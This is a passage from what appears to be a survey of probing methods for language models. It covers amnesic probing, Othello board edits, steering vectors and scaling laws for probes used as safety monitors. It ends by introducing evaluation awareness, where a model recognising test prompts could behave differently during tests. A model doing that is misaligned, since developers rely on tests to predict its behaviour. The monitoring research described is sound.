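| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | (0.5, −0.5) |

The old probe no longer works, but a new one can still classify three of the four states correctly by predicting class 1 whenever the first entry is positive. INLP trains another probe on h′, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common class. Here the second round would turn every state into (0, 0), which also erases anything else the states contained.

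On word vectors, 35 rounds of INLP lowered a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-associated from female-associated words from 100 to 49.3 percent, but a small neural network still reached 85.0 percent. INLP removes a property only for linear probes, so the later layers of a language model, which are not linear, could still use it.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words. They removed one property at a time from the last layer's hidden states and had BERT predict words from what remained. With nothing removed, BERT was right 94 percent of the time, because in this version of the test the input included the word it had to predict.

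Removing hundreds of directions would harm any model, whatever they encode, so the researchers removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table gives percentages except in the third column.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed, of 768 | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
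| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, but BERT predicted words just as well after that information was removed. BERT may still have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was only 0.085 (p = 0.871). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with six properties a correlation would have to be almost 0.9 to be statistically significant. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence because it clearly shows that a probe can decode a property that the last step does not need.

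The effects also aren't directly comparable between properties, because INLP removed 738 directions for one property and 22 for another. Elazar and colleagues therefore avoid ranking the properties by importance.

In a second control, the researchers gave the correct labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained its output step. Word accuracy recovered to over 92 percent for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 73.8 percent. INLP had evidently removed a lot of other information along with that property.

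When BERT filled in masked words, removing information about the 12 part-of-speech classes lowered its accuracy on conjunctions from 78.0 to 4.3 percent, but on nouns only from 42.9 to 34.3 percent. In some sentences, it then predicted "rotate" instead of "and". This makes sense if knowing the part of speech nearly determines which conjunction fits but leaves thousands of possible nouns.

The layers where a property is easiest to decode may not be the ones where removing it matters most. With the words visible, part of speech was decodable with over 80 percent accuracy in every layer, but removing it did the most damage in layer 11 of 12. When it was removed from any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of the information. A small effect in an early layer is therefore hard to interpret, because later layers may rebuild the removed information.

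### Removing fewer directions

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties in the table. INLP needed more rounds for the 45 part-of-speech classes, and random removal now did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties. Under this control, those two results are not evidence that BERT uses those properties.

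They also tried two methods that remove far fewer directions. *Mean projection* removes one direction per class, which is the mean hidden state of that class minus the mean of all other examples. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had found that one such projection hides gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, while changing the rest of the space less. In the worked example, removing the difference-in-means direction (2, 1) makes the two class means equal in one step and leaves the other dimension intact. The second method, from *LEACE* (2023), provably removes all linear information about the property.

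Mean projection removed 41 directions to erase grammatical relations and lowered word accuracy from 94.1 to 79.5 percent. LEACE lowered it to 86.8 percent. In both cases, a probe's accuracy on the relations fell to 14.3 percent, close to the 11.4 percent from always guessing the most common relation. Removing 41 random directions lowered word accuracy by less than half a point. BERT's predictions therefore depend on information removed along with grammatical relations, but accuracy falls by 7 to 15 points, not 87. Most of the original drop probably came from damage to other information.

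Even a precise method removes whatever correlates with the label in the data. In the earlier example of statements about Paris, removing the first probe's direction would mostly remove the association between the two names, and a researcher might wrongly attribute the resulting errors to the loss of information about truth. Balanced data or minimal pairs reduce this problem.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured such side effects in BERT with sentences like "the boy with the keys … the door". The number of "boy" should decide between "lock" and "locks", and the number of "keys" should not matter. Separate probes checked whether each intervention had fully changed the subject's number (completeness, C) and left the other noun's number alone. Canby and colleagues call the second quantity selectivity, S, in a different sense from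 Hewitt and Liang's. They combined the two into

R = 2CS / (C + S)

so an intervention with C = 0.9 and S = 0.5 scores 0.64. No method was reliable in every layer, but methods that changed singular to plural, or the reverse, were far more reliable than methods that removed number altogether.

### Editing the board in Othello

Changing a property's value also lets researchers make a more specific prediction, that the model should behave as if the new value were true. Marks and Tegmark tested truth directions this way, and Gurnee and Tegmark intervened on single neurons in their study of space and time. The best-known example uses the board game Othello, in which two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any opposing discs they enclose.

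Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in 20 million random legal games. The training data contained only lists of moves such as "E3", without the board or the rules. The model's top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time. To test whether it had memorised games, they trained another copy without any game that opened with C5. That copy made an illegal prediction 0.02 percent of the time on the full range of games.

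They then probed for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had at least 20 percent error. A probe that was a small neural network had as little as 1.7 percent error, compared with about 26 percent on a transformer with random weights.

To test whether the model used this information, they chose one square and altered the hidden states until the probe reported a different disc there. Each step of the edit was

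h′ = h − α ∂L/∂h

where L is the probe's loss when the altered board counts as correct, and α sets the size of the step. This is ordinary probe training in reverse, with the probe's weights fixed and the hidden state changing. They edited the last token's hidden states from layer 4 upwards, because later layers otherwise drew on unedited information and partly undid the change.

If N moves are legal on the altered board, the model's N most probable moves should be exactly those. The model made 0.12 errors per position after the edit and 2.68 without it, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones. On boards that no legal game can reach, it made 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it. The model's moves therefore respond to the edited board.

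### Why the first linear probes failed

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe is enough to read the board if the squares are labelled "mine", "yours" and "empty" relative to the player whose turn it is. On the same model, linear probes reached at most 75.0 percent accuracy with colour labels and 99.6 percent with these relative labels. Always guessing the most likely colour for a square at that point in the game gave 61.8 percent.

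The reason is similar to the one in the earlier example with two coin tosses. For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc is black exactly when m × t = 1. A small neural network can compute this product, but no weighted sum of m and t can. The poor linear result therefore came from the researchers' choice of labels, and concluding that the model had no linear representation of the board would have been a mistake.

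The relative labels also simplify the edit to adding a vector,

h′ = h + αv

where v is the probe's direction for, say, "mine". This left 0.10 errors per position after changing a disc's owner and 0.02 after erasing a disc. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the probing to a range of other language models.

The model apparently doesn't rely only on the board to choose moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, and more often towards the end. Most squares are full in late positions, so simpler rules may be enough. Editing the board still changed the moves in these positions, with 0.112 errors. A successful edit shows that the model can respond to the board information, but it doesn't rule out other ways of reaching the same output.

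### Hidden states the model would never produce

An edit can create a hidden state unlike any that arises from real text. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural hidden states fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin, including the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues also measured shifts away from the natural states in three common kinds of intervention, including edits along a difference between means.

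Such a shift is harmless if it does not affect the following layers. For example, adding a vector in the nullspace of the next layer's weights does not change what that layer computes. But a shift can activate a pathway that natural states never activate, and this pathway might happen to produce the behaviour the researcher expected. The edit would then seem to confirm a false hypothesis about how the model normally works.

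Li and colleagues included unreachable Othello boards as an especially hard test, since these boards could not have appeared in training. Editing the hidden states worked on these boards, which is good evidence that the board representation can control the model's moves. It is weaker evidence about ordinary play, for which the reachable boards are more relevant. Comparing edited states with natural ones is a useful check in both cases. Grant and colleagues reduced the difference between them in one method by penalising it during training.

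Changing a model's hidden states can also change its behaviour when a simple readout does not recover the right answer from them. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, added *function vectors* to the hidden states of six models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each vector was the mean hidden state after prompts with correct worked examples of a task minus the mean after prompts with incorrect ones. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, adding the vector made the model do the task even though the *logit lens*, which applies the model's own output layer to earlier hidden states, had not recovered the right answer from any layer beforehand. In 3 combinations, the logit lens recovered the right answer but the vector did not make the model do the task.

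This does not show that a probe would have failed to decode the answers, because Nadaf did not train one on them. The vector may also have caused the model to compute answers that the unmodified model had not yet computed.

### One vector, four behaviours

Many of these experiments rely on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that concepts correspond to directions in the space of hidden states. As Chris Olah of Anthropic describes it, the more strongly a concept is present, the longer the vector in its direction should be, and a combination of concepts should be represented by the sum of their vectors.

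In a November note, *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) gives a counterexample to each. For the first, Hewitt trained a single vector and four multipliers. Adding the vector to the hidden states steers the model towards one of four tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment, depending on which multiplier scales it. For the second, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer the model towards their own task but whose sum steers it towards an unrelated third task.

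One objection is that gradient descent found these vectors because they have odd effects, and that they are not natural features of the model. Hewitt replies that difference-in-means vectors are no more natural, and that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better. This is a strong reply to those who take successful steering as proof that a direction represents a concept. It is less convincing as a claim about the hidden states that real text produces, because an optimised vector may push hidden states well outside their usual range.

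The consequences for linear probes are limited but real. A probe with weights w on the edited layer gives the score

w·(h + αv) + b = w·h + b + α(w·v)

so for a given hidden state the score rises or falls in a straight line as α grows. Suppose a behaviour appears at the second-lowest strength and not at the others. If the probe's score is above its threshold there, it must also be above it at either the lowest strength or the two higher ones. No linear probe on that layer could therefore identify this behaviour correctly at all four strengths. A probe on a later layer might, after the model has processed the vector.

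None of this changes a probe's accuracy on ordinary text. Hewitt accepts that linear probes work well and that some directions may really be linear, but objects to researchers relying on linearity. A high probe score does not show that the model will treat the probe's direction as the same concept at every strength and in every combination.

In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla compared steering vectors for 950 concepts with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into many separate features. A vector's 20 strongest features included one matching its concept at most 0.4 percent of the time. This result depends on how well the autoencoder's features capture those concepts, but it is another reason not to infer what a direction represents from its effect on behaviour.

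### The encoding probe

Probe accuracies are also a poor way to compare how prominent two properties are. In the speech model wav2vec2, a probe identified the speaker with 94.5 percent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 percent, but these are different tasks with different numbers of classes. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reversed the direction of prediction. Their *encoding probe* uses ridge regression to reconstruct the hidden states from known features of the input, such as part of speech, word vectors or the speaker's identity. Its error is the unexplained variance,

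UV = 1 − R²

and the contribution of a feature is the UV without that feature minus the UV with all features. Because every feature helps to predict the same hidden states, the contributions share a scale. A feature also gets no credit for what the others already explain.

In wav2vec2, speech sounds contributed more to the reconstruction than speaker identity did, although speaker identity was easier to decode. This mismatch between decoding and contribution was even clearer in a version trained further to identify speakers. In its top layers, an ordinary probe could still decode speech sounds above chance, but they contributed almost nothing.

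In BERT, word vectors contributed more to the reconstruction than syntactic features did, and adding either set to the other improved it. This is evidence against the idea that syntax is decodable only because particular words tend to have particular grammatical roles. However, a set of features can explain more variance just because it is larger or more detailed, so the two sets should be compared cautiously.

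Shen and colleagues stress that the method is still observational. Suppose A and B are independent features that are each 1 or −1 equally often, and the hidden state is (10A, B). An ordinary linear probe decodes both perfectly. In an encoding probe, A contributes 0.99 and B only 0.01, because nearly all the variance is in the first entry. But if the next layer reads only the second entry, the model uses B and not A, and only an intervention would reveal this.

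## Measuring how decodability changes with model size

Probes often score higher on larger models, for instance when they predict coordinates from Llama 2 or grammaticality across 25 models. Larger models may represent such properties better, but they also have wider hidden states, more layers and sometimes a different training history, each of which can change a probe's score.

### What a fair comparison needs

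The models should come from one family, because its sizes usually share an architecture, a tokenizer and training text. Two sizes are too few to estimate the effect of size reliably. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) probed seven sizes of Qwen2.5 for the truth of factual statements, and estimated the effect of size from each set of consecutive sizes. With two sizes, the estimated effect of doubling the model ranged from a 6 percent increase in probe error to a 33 percent decrease. With four sizes, where the largest model was about ten or more times the size of the smallest, every estimate was a decrease of 11 to 16 percent.

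The models should also be at the same stage of training. On the truth task, the chat version of each Qwen2.5 model had 13 to 40 percent less probe error than the base version, so mixing the two can create or hide a trend with size. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed three sizes of OLMo-2 through pretraining, but the checkpoints for the 7-billion-parameter model end at 34 billion tokens, so that model's low probe score is weak evidence about the effect of size.

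A comparison across model sizes should use the same data, the same kind of probe, and labels that mean the same thing for every model. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) reports that probes consistently perform better on larger models, based on Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. But those probes predict each model's own behavior, so the labels differ between models, and the probes may perform better simply because larger models behave more predictably.

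AUROC cannot exceed 1, so its gains shrink as a probe improves. If AUROC rises from 0.80 to 0.90 and then to 0.95, the second gain is half the first, but probe error (1 − AUROC) halves both times. Wu and Wei therefore plot probe error on a logarithmic scale. The datasets must also be hard enough to leave room for improvement. On seven of 14 publicly available safety datasets, Wu and Wei's probe on Qwen2.5-7B already had an AUROC of at least 0.90 after training on 32 labels, and a bag-of-words classifier scored between 0.70 and 1.00 on all 14.

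Layers also need to be chosen the same way for every model. The best layer for judging truth was 64 to 80 percent of the way through the network at every Qwen2.5 size. Using the last layer instead raised probe error by 0.084 in the smallest model but by only 0.018 in the largest. Always probing the last layer, as the grammaticality study did, can therefore produce a steeper trend with model size than probing the best layer. But choosing the best layer can inflate scores more in models with more layers, and the largest Qwen2.5 model has 80 while the smallest has 24. Probing every model at the same few relative depths, and choosing among them on validation data, reduces both problems.

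### Wider hidden states

Width grows from 896 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 8,192 in the largest. A linear probe on one layer of the largest model therefore has about nine times as many weights and, by Cover's result, can fit random labels for about nine times as many examples.

Extra weights do not always help on unseen examples. Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, analysed a simplified version of probing. Its first stage finds the m directions in which unlabelled data vary most. The second fits a linear regression without a penalty on those directions, using n labelled examples. Noise in the labels then adds error in proportion to

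min(γ, 1) / |γ − 1|, where γ = m/n

With 10,000 labels, this factor is 0.10 for 896 directions and 4.5 for 8,192, and it grows without limit as m approaches n. A wide model could therefore look worse than a narrow one just because the researcher had too few labels. A penalty on the weights reduces this effect if the researcher tunes it separately for each model. In the analysis, keeping very few directions worked best when unlabelled data were plentiful and labels were scarce, while keeping more worked better when unlabelled data were limited.

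Researchers can control for width by projecting every model's hidden states to the same number of dimensions, usually with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variation. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) keeps 64 directions, partly to make its probes comparable. This reduction can have little effect on probe performance. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026), probes on 100 components did nearly as well as probes on the full hidden states, and Barenholtz's reduction to 300 directions barely changed the results for geography.

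A projection can distort the comparison too. If the property lies along a direction with little variance, PCA might keep that direction in one model and discard it in another. A random projection to m dimensions ignores variance, but on average it keeps only a fraction m/d of any direction's squared length, where d is the width. If noise is equally strong in all directions, the distance between two classes relative to the noise shrinks by a factor of √(m/d). With 64 dimensions, that leaves 27 percent of the original separation at width 896 and 9 percent at width 8,192, so the wider model loses more. Reporting results at several values of m alongside the result at full width is safer.

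The other control is an untrained model of the same width and depth at each size. If probe scores rise as steeply with size on the untrained models as on the trained ones, pretraining does not explain the trend. Since untrained networks can do surprisingly well with many labels, the comparison should cover several label counts. Random-label controls are also worth repeating at every size. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) ran probes with random labels and with random embeddings on seven models, including four sizes of Qwen2.5.

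### Two laws for probe error

Yuchen Wu of the University of Washington and Jerry Wei of Anthropic released their study in October 2026. They wanted to predict how well a probe would monitor a model for safety problems before anyone had trained it. They probed 20 base models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on six tasks. Two tasks were truth judgement and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim. The other four involved breaches of a content policy and harmful requests, including requests hidden inside other text.

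All six datasets consist of minimal pairs. In the truth data, for example, one version of a statement says that someone served in the United States Army, and the other says the Marine Corps. The test statements cover kinds of fact that do not occur in the training data. Wu and Wei trained each probe three times at each of ten label counts, from 32 to a million, and tested it on 36,000 examples.

They compared two linear probes. The *last-token probe* is a logistic regression on one layer's hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The *all-layer probe* joins the hidden states from every layer, scores each token, smooths the scores along the text and takes the highest score. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for the all-layer probe.

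With a million labels, probe error for truth judgement on Qwen2.5 fell from 0.18 in the smallest model to 0.056 in the largest. On logarithmic axes the seven points lie close to a straight line, which corresponds to a power law,

E(N) = A N^(−α), with A = 0.15 and α = 0.22

where N is the number of parameters in billions. E(N) is the *floor*, the error that remains however many labels the researcher adds. Each doubling of the model multiplies it by 2^(−0.22) = 0.86. Halving it takes a model about 23 times as large.

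With few labels, probe error starts near 0.5, which is chance. Wu and Wei describe its fall towards the floor as

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N), with B = 3,400

where D is the number of labels. The last fraction is the share of the distance from chance to the floor that the probe has yet to cover. It is 1 with no labels and one half when D = B/√N.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, the floor is 0.15 × 7^(−0.22) = 0.098. With 10,000 labels, D√N is about 26,500, so the fraction is 3,400/29,900 = 0.114. The predicted error is 0.098 + 0.402 × 0.114 = 0.144. For 72 billion parameters, the floor is 0.059, the fraction is 0.039 and the predicted error is 0.076. The same calculation gives:

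| Parameters | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.444 | 0.280 | 0.175 |
| 7 billion | 0.324 | 0.144 | 0.098 |
| 72 billion | 0.185 | 0.076 | 0.059 |

At 1,000 labels, a probe on the smallest model is still close to chance, while one on the largest has an AUROC above 0.8. The gap between them shrinks from 0.26 at that point to 0.12 at the floor, where more labels no longer help. A study therefore needs many labels to measure how much a linear probe can eventually extract from each model. With few labels, it mostly measures how quickly the probe learns.

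These values are smoothed, and individual models can differ from them considerably. The formula gives about 8,600 labels for the 7-billion-parameter model to reach an error of 0.15, but it needed 16,000 in the experiment. The largest model reached an error of 0.15 with 790 labels, where the formula gives 0.21. Across all 70 measurements on this task, the measured error typically differed from the formula's value by 0.030, and by at most 0.115.

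Much of that comes from using one constant B for every size. The next table compares B/√N with the number of labels needed to cover half the distance, fitted separately for each model.

| Qwen2.5 model | Width | Weights in the all-layer probe | Half-way point, fitted | Half-way point, B/√N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 896 | 21,504 | 8,177 | 4,857 |
| 1.5B | 1,536 | 43,008 | 2,036 | 2,740 |
| 3B | 2,048 | 73,728 | 975 | 1,934 |
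| 7B | 3,584 | 100,352 | 2,132 | 1,232 |
| 14B | 5,120 | 245,760 | 846 | 885 |
| 32B | 5,120 | 327,680 | 1,356 | 594 |
| 72B | 8,192 | 655,360 | 243 | 399 |

The number of labels needed clearly falls overall as models grow, but the 3-billion-parameter model needed fewer than half as many as the 7-billion one. The square root is also less well established than the size law. When Wu and Wei let the exponent of N in the label law vary instead of fixing it at 0.5, they got 0.51 for Qwen2.5 on this task, but the values ranged from 0.11 to 0.64 across the five families and from 0.12 to 0.40 on the other five tasks.

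### Differences between families, tasks and probes

The power law also described the other four families on truth judgement, with different constants. No model was more than 0.018 from its family's line.

| Family | Sizes probed | α | Fall in floor per doubling | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4, from 0.8B to 9B | 0.405 | 24% | 404 |
| Gemma-4 | 4, from E2B to 31B | 0.335 | 21% | 1,252 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7, from 0.5B to 72B | 0.216 | 14% | 3,427 |
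| OLMo-3 | 2, 7B and 32B | 0.174 | 11% | 2,848 |
| Ministral-3 | 3, from 3B to 14B | 0.104 | 7% | 1,449 |

The exponents for OLMo-3 and Ministral-3 may be low partly because few model sizes were available, since sets of Qwen2.5 models covering similarly narrow size ranges gave exponents both above and below theirs. The exponents for Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 are higher than those from any of these sets, so those differences are probably real. An exponent from one family is therefore a poor predictor of the exponent in another.

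Probe error fell with model size in all 30 combinations of task and model family, for both kinds of probe, though it barely fell for policy violations in Gemma-4 (α = 0.04). On Qwen2.5, each doubling of model size lowered the error floor by 11 percent for policy violations and by 25 percent for harmful requests and sycophancy.

The size trend also depends on the probe. With a million labels, the all-layer probe beat the last-token probe by 0.08 AUROC on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and by less than 0.005 on the two largest. The small model's hidden states therefore contain information about truth that a linear probe misses when it reads only one layer at one token. Using only the last-token probe gives a steeper trend (α = 0.28 instead of 0.22), partly because it misses more in small models. With few labels, the last-token probe did better than the all-layer probe, by up to 0.28 AUROC on the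 largest model with 32 labels.

Size is ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, because only some of their parameters are active for each token. A Qwen3.5 model with about 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, had a last-token probe error of 0.044. The family's trend line gives an error of 0.028 for a dense model with about 35 billion parameters and 0.089 for one with 3 billion.

### Predicting larger models

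To test whether their law predicts models it was not fitted to, Wu and Wei fitted it to the three or more smallest models of a family and predicted the floor of the next size up. Across 72 cases, the prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72 percent and within 0.05 in 97 percent. Extending a straight line through the two largest fitted models came within 0.02 in 54 percent.

Relative error is a stricter measure, because a prediction that misses by 0.02 is off by a third when the probe error is 0.06. The law's median relative error was 19 percent, compared with 26 percent for a no-change rule, which predicts that the next model will do as well as the last one. This test is not very demanding, because neighbouring sizes differ so little. A harder test used only the models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to predict the probe error of those with 32 and 72 billion. The law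 was within 0.02 in 68 percent of 22 cases, and the no-change rule in 23 percent.

Predictions for smaller numbers of labels were less accurate. Over whole learning curves, 47 percent of the predictions for the next larger model were off by no more than 0.02. The predictions were still useful for choosing between more labels and a larger model. In 45 cases where one option required at least twice as much computation as the other, the laws correctly predicted which required less 33 times. The best alternative method, switching to the larger model once the current learning curve flattened, was right 26 times.

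### Is width behind the law?

Accurate predictions of probe error do not explain why it falls. Wu and Wei ran no control tasks, and they do not report results for untrained models or equal-dimension projections at each size. The missing control tasks matter less than usual for truth judgement, because the probe is tested on kinds of facts that were absent from its training data, so memorising words can help it little. Minimal pairs also remove most text cues, but not all. For example, people's given names often resemble their full names, and a classifier given only the text reached an AUROC of 0.85 on test statements about given names.

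Width is harder to rule out as an alternative to model size. When Wu and Wei replaced size with width in the label law, the typical deviation rose only from 0.023 to 0.024. They also used size and width to predict the floor of a model left out of the fit. The two did about equally well across all six tasks, but width did better when only truth judgement was considered. Size and width grow together within a model family, so results like these cannot separate their effects.

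The number of layers is a less likely explanation. In three pairs of models with the same number of layers but different sizes, the larger model's error was lower by about as much as the size law predicts. One pair is the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, which have 28 layers each, but the larger one is also more than twice as wide.

Wu and Wei tried probes that project the hidden state to 16 dimensions before scoring it, and these did about as well as the ordinary last-token probe. This doesn't control for width, because two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one weighted sum, which can still give a separate weight to every entry of the hidden state. A proper control would fix the projection to 16 dimensions before training the probe on any labels.

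### Factual self-awareness in Pythia

A trend with model size is especially hard to interpret when the labels depend on the model. In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) tested whether hidden states predict that a model is about to recall a fact correctly. They gave models prompts such as "The director of the movie Inception is" and probed the last token. A fact counted as "known" if more of the correct answer's tokens were among the model's 500 most probable than in the least probable 30 percent of its vocabulary, and as "forgotten" in the opposite case. A model therefore would not necessarily state a fact that counted as known.

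Their results on unseen examples for four Pythia models were:

| Model | AUROC | Accuracy | Baseline accuracy | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.551 | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.000 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.842 | 0.831 | 0.803 | 0.028 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.857 | 0.827 | 0.746 | 0.081 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.846 | 0.794 | 0.674 | 0.120 |

The probe's gain over a baseline that always guesses the more common class rose with every increase in model size, but its accuracy was lowest on the largest model. The gain grew because the baseline fell faster than the probe's accuracy. In Pythia, most facts counted as forgotten, and as larger models recalled more of them, the two classes became closer in size, so guessing the more common class was right less often. Tamoyan and colleagues instead take the rising gain as a sign of more robust representations in larger models.

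AUROC does not depend on class balance, and it was flat from 1.4 billion parameters upwards. The data therefore support a threshold between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, with no clear improvement above it. Two Gemma 2 models fit this pattern, with AUROCs of 0.896 and 0.903, although the smaller one had the larger gain over its baseline. The paper similarly concludes that the signal requires a minimum model size but does not grow in proportion to size.

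Tamoyan and colleagues also probed checkpoints of the 1.4-billion-parameter model at intervals of 5,000 steps. Before the model was trained, the probe's accuracy was at the baseline. As the model trained, accuracy rose quickly and levelled off on the probe's training examples, and improved more gradually on unseen examples. Accuracy is again a weak measure, because the probe on the finished model beats its baseline by less than 3 points. The probe may have learned which kinds of fact are hard to recall. An input-only baseline given just the type of fact could test this.

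### Capacity, exposure and training

Larger models might do better because they have more capacity, have seen each fact more often, or have trained for longer. Within a family like Pythia, whose models all trained on the same text, only capacity can differ. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* provides the cleanest case, because the answer is in the prompt and the model needs no stored facts. The probe had to identify the value that the prompt had assigned to a queried item. Its accuracy stayed near chance in the Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters, and reached 0.65 to 0.71 in those with a billion or more. As with factual self-awareness, accuracy rose once models passed a certain size and then leveled off. The letter study also suggests that the improvement comes more from computation than from storage, since the growth there appeared only in late layers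 after a question.

For stored facts, capacity and exposure interact. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often the two halves of a fact, such as a country and its largest city, occurred together in the pretraining text. They then tested whether one linear map,

o ≈ βWs + b

could replace the model's own computation for a whole relation. Here s is the hidden state of the subject at a middle layer, o is the final hidden state from which the model produces its answer, and β is a scaling factor. They did not train W on labels, as one would train a probe. They calculated it from eight examples by measuring how small changes in s affect o.

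The main score, *causality*, is the share of cases in which editing s with this map makes the model give another subject's answer, for example that Miles Davis played the guitar. Across relations, causality correlated at 0.82 with how often subject and object occurred together, compared with 0.66 for the subject's frequency alone and 0.59 for the object's. Average causality exceeded 0.9 once a relation's subject-object pairs had occurred together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. For the OLMo models, which have public checkpoints, this held both early and late in training.

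If these thresholds hold generally, a relation whose pairs occur together 2,000 times on average would have a linear structure in OLMo-7B but not in OLMo-1B. Larger models would therefore have more linear relations, even when trained on the same text. Merullo and colleagues caution that three models are too few to establish an effect of size. The evidence is also correlational. A model can recall facts without such a structure. For example, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84 percent of the time with five examples in the prompt, but causality for that relation was only 44 percent. Its pairs had occurred together about 21 times on average.

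Knowing more facts is unlikely to fully explain why larger models do better. Wu and Wei's sycophancy data include only facts that the chat version of the smallest Qwen2.5 model judged correctly in both their true and false forms. Probe error on these data still fell by 25 percent with each doubling of model size, faster than for truth judgement. This is a rough check, because only about one in eight pairs of true and false statements met the condition, and some probably met it by luck.

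Probe error also falls with further training at a fixed model size. Wu and Wei applied the last-token probe for truth to checkpoints of OLMo-3. In the 7-billion-parameter model, error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first training stage and 0.105 at the end of the second. The 32-billion-parameter model ended its first stage at 0.103, so the second stage lowered the smaller model's error about as much as a more than fourfold increase in size would have. Newer model families also have lower error at a given size. By the fitted line, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model should have an error of about 0.055 with the all-layer probe, the same as the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. In these comparisons, both the length of training and the training text change, and differences between families can also come from architecture.

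Other properties become decodable almost at once. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), the probes read 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 steps of OLMo-2 1B, about 76 billion tokens. One set distinguished sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman". Averaged over layers, its accuracy reached 94 percent by step 4,000 and was 95 percent at step 36,000. Three other probes learned more slowly:

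| Property | Accuracy from words alone | First checkpoint with 70% probe accuracy | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.960 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.976 |
| Moral meaning that depends on context | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.769 |
| Correct syntax | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.774 |

The order follows how well a bag of words separates the examples, so an early rise in probe accuracy may reflect little more than the model starting to distinguish the relevant words. The evidence is better for the third property, which concerns pairs such as lying to protect a brother and lying to humiliate him. In the finished model, a probe trained on three types of these sentences classified a fourth type with 85 percent accuracy, compared with 60 percent for a bag of words.

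The early plateau and the long decline in OLMo-3 are compatible because the probes measure different things. A few billion tokens contain many uses of "betrayed" but few mentions of most individual people in Wikidata. Longer training should therefore hardly help with common word meanings and help most with rare facts, which fits the co-occurrence thresholds. No study has varied size, exposure and training length separately for the same property, so how much each contributes to the growth is unknown.

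Reblitz-Richardson suggests a second measure for when accuracy has levelled off: the amount of random noise that must be added to the hidden states to bring the probe's accuracy below 60 percent. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, this amount fell from 18.3 to 4.7 while accuracy hardly changed. Most of the fall came from a change in the size of the activations. When the noise was scaled to the typical activation size in each layer, the amount rose only from 13.8 to 15.0. Comparisons between models of different sizes would need the same correction, since a fixed amount of noise disturbs small activations more than large ones.

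## A disputed size trend: recognising an evaluation

Wu and Wei found that probe error fell with model size on all six of their tasks. For *evaluation awareness*, however, two studies using nearly the same probe found conflicting trends with size. The term here only means telling test prompts from ordinary use. Evaluation awareness matters because developers rely on tests to predict how a model will behave after release, and a model that recognises a test could behave differently during it.

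### The probe and its score

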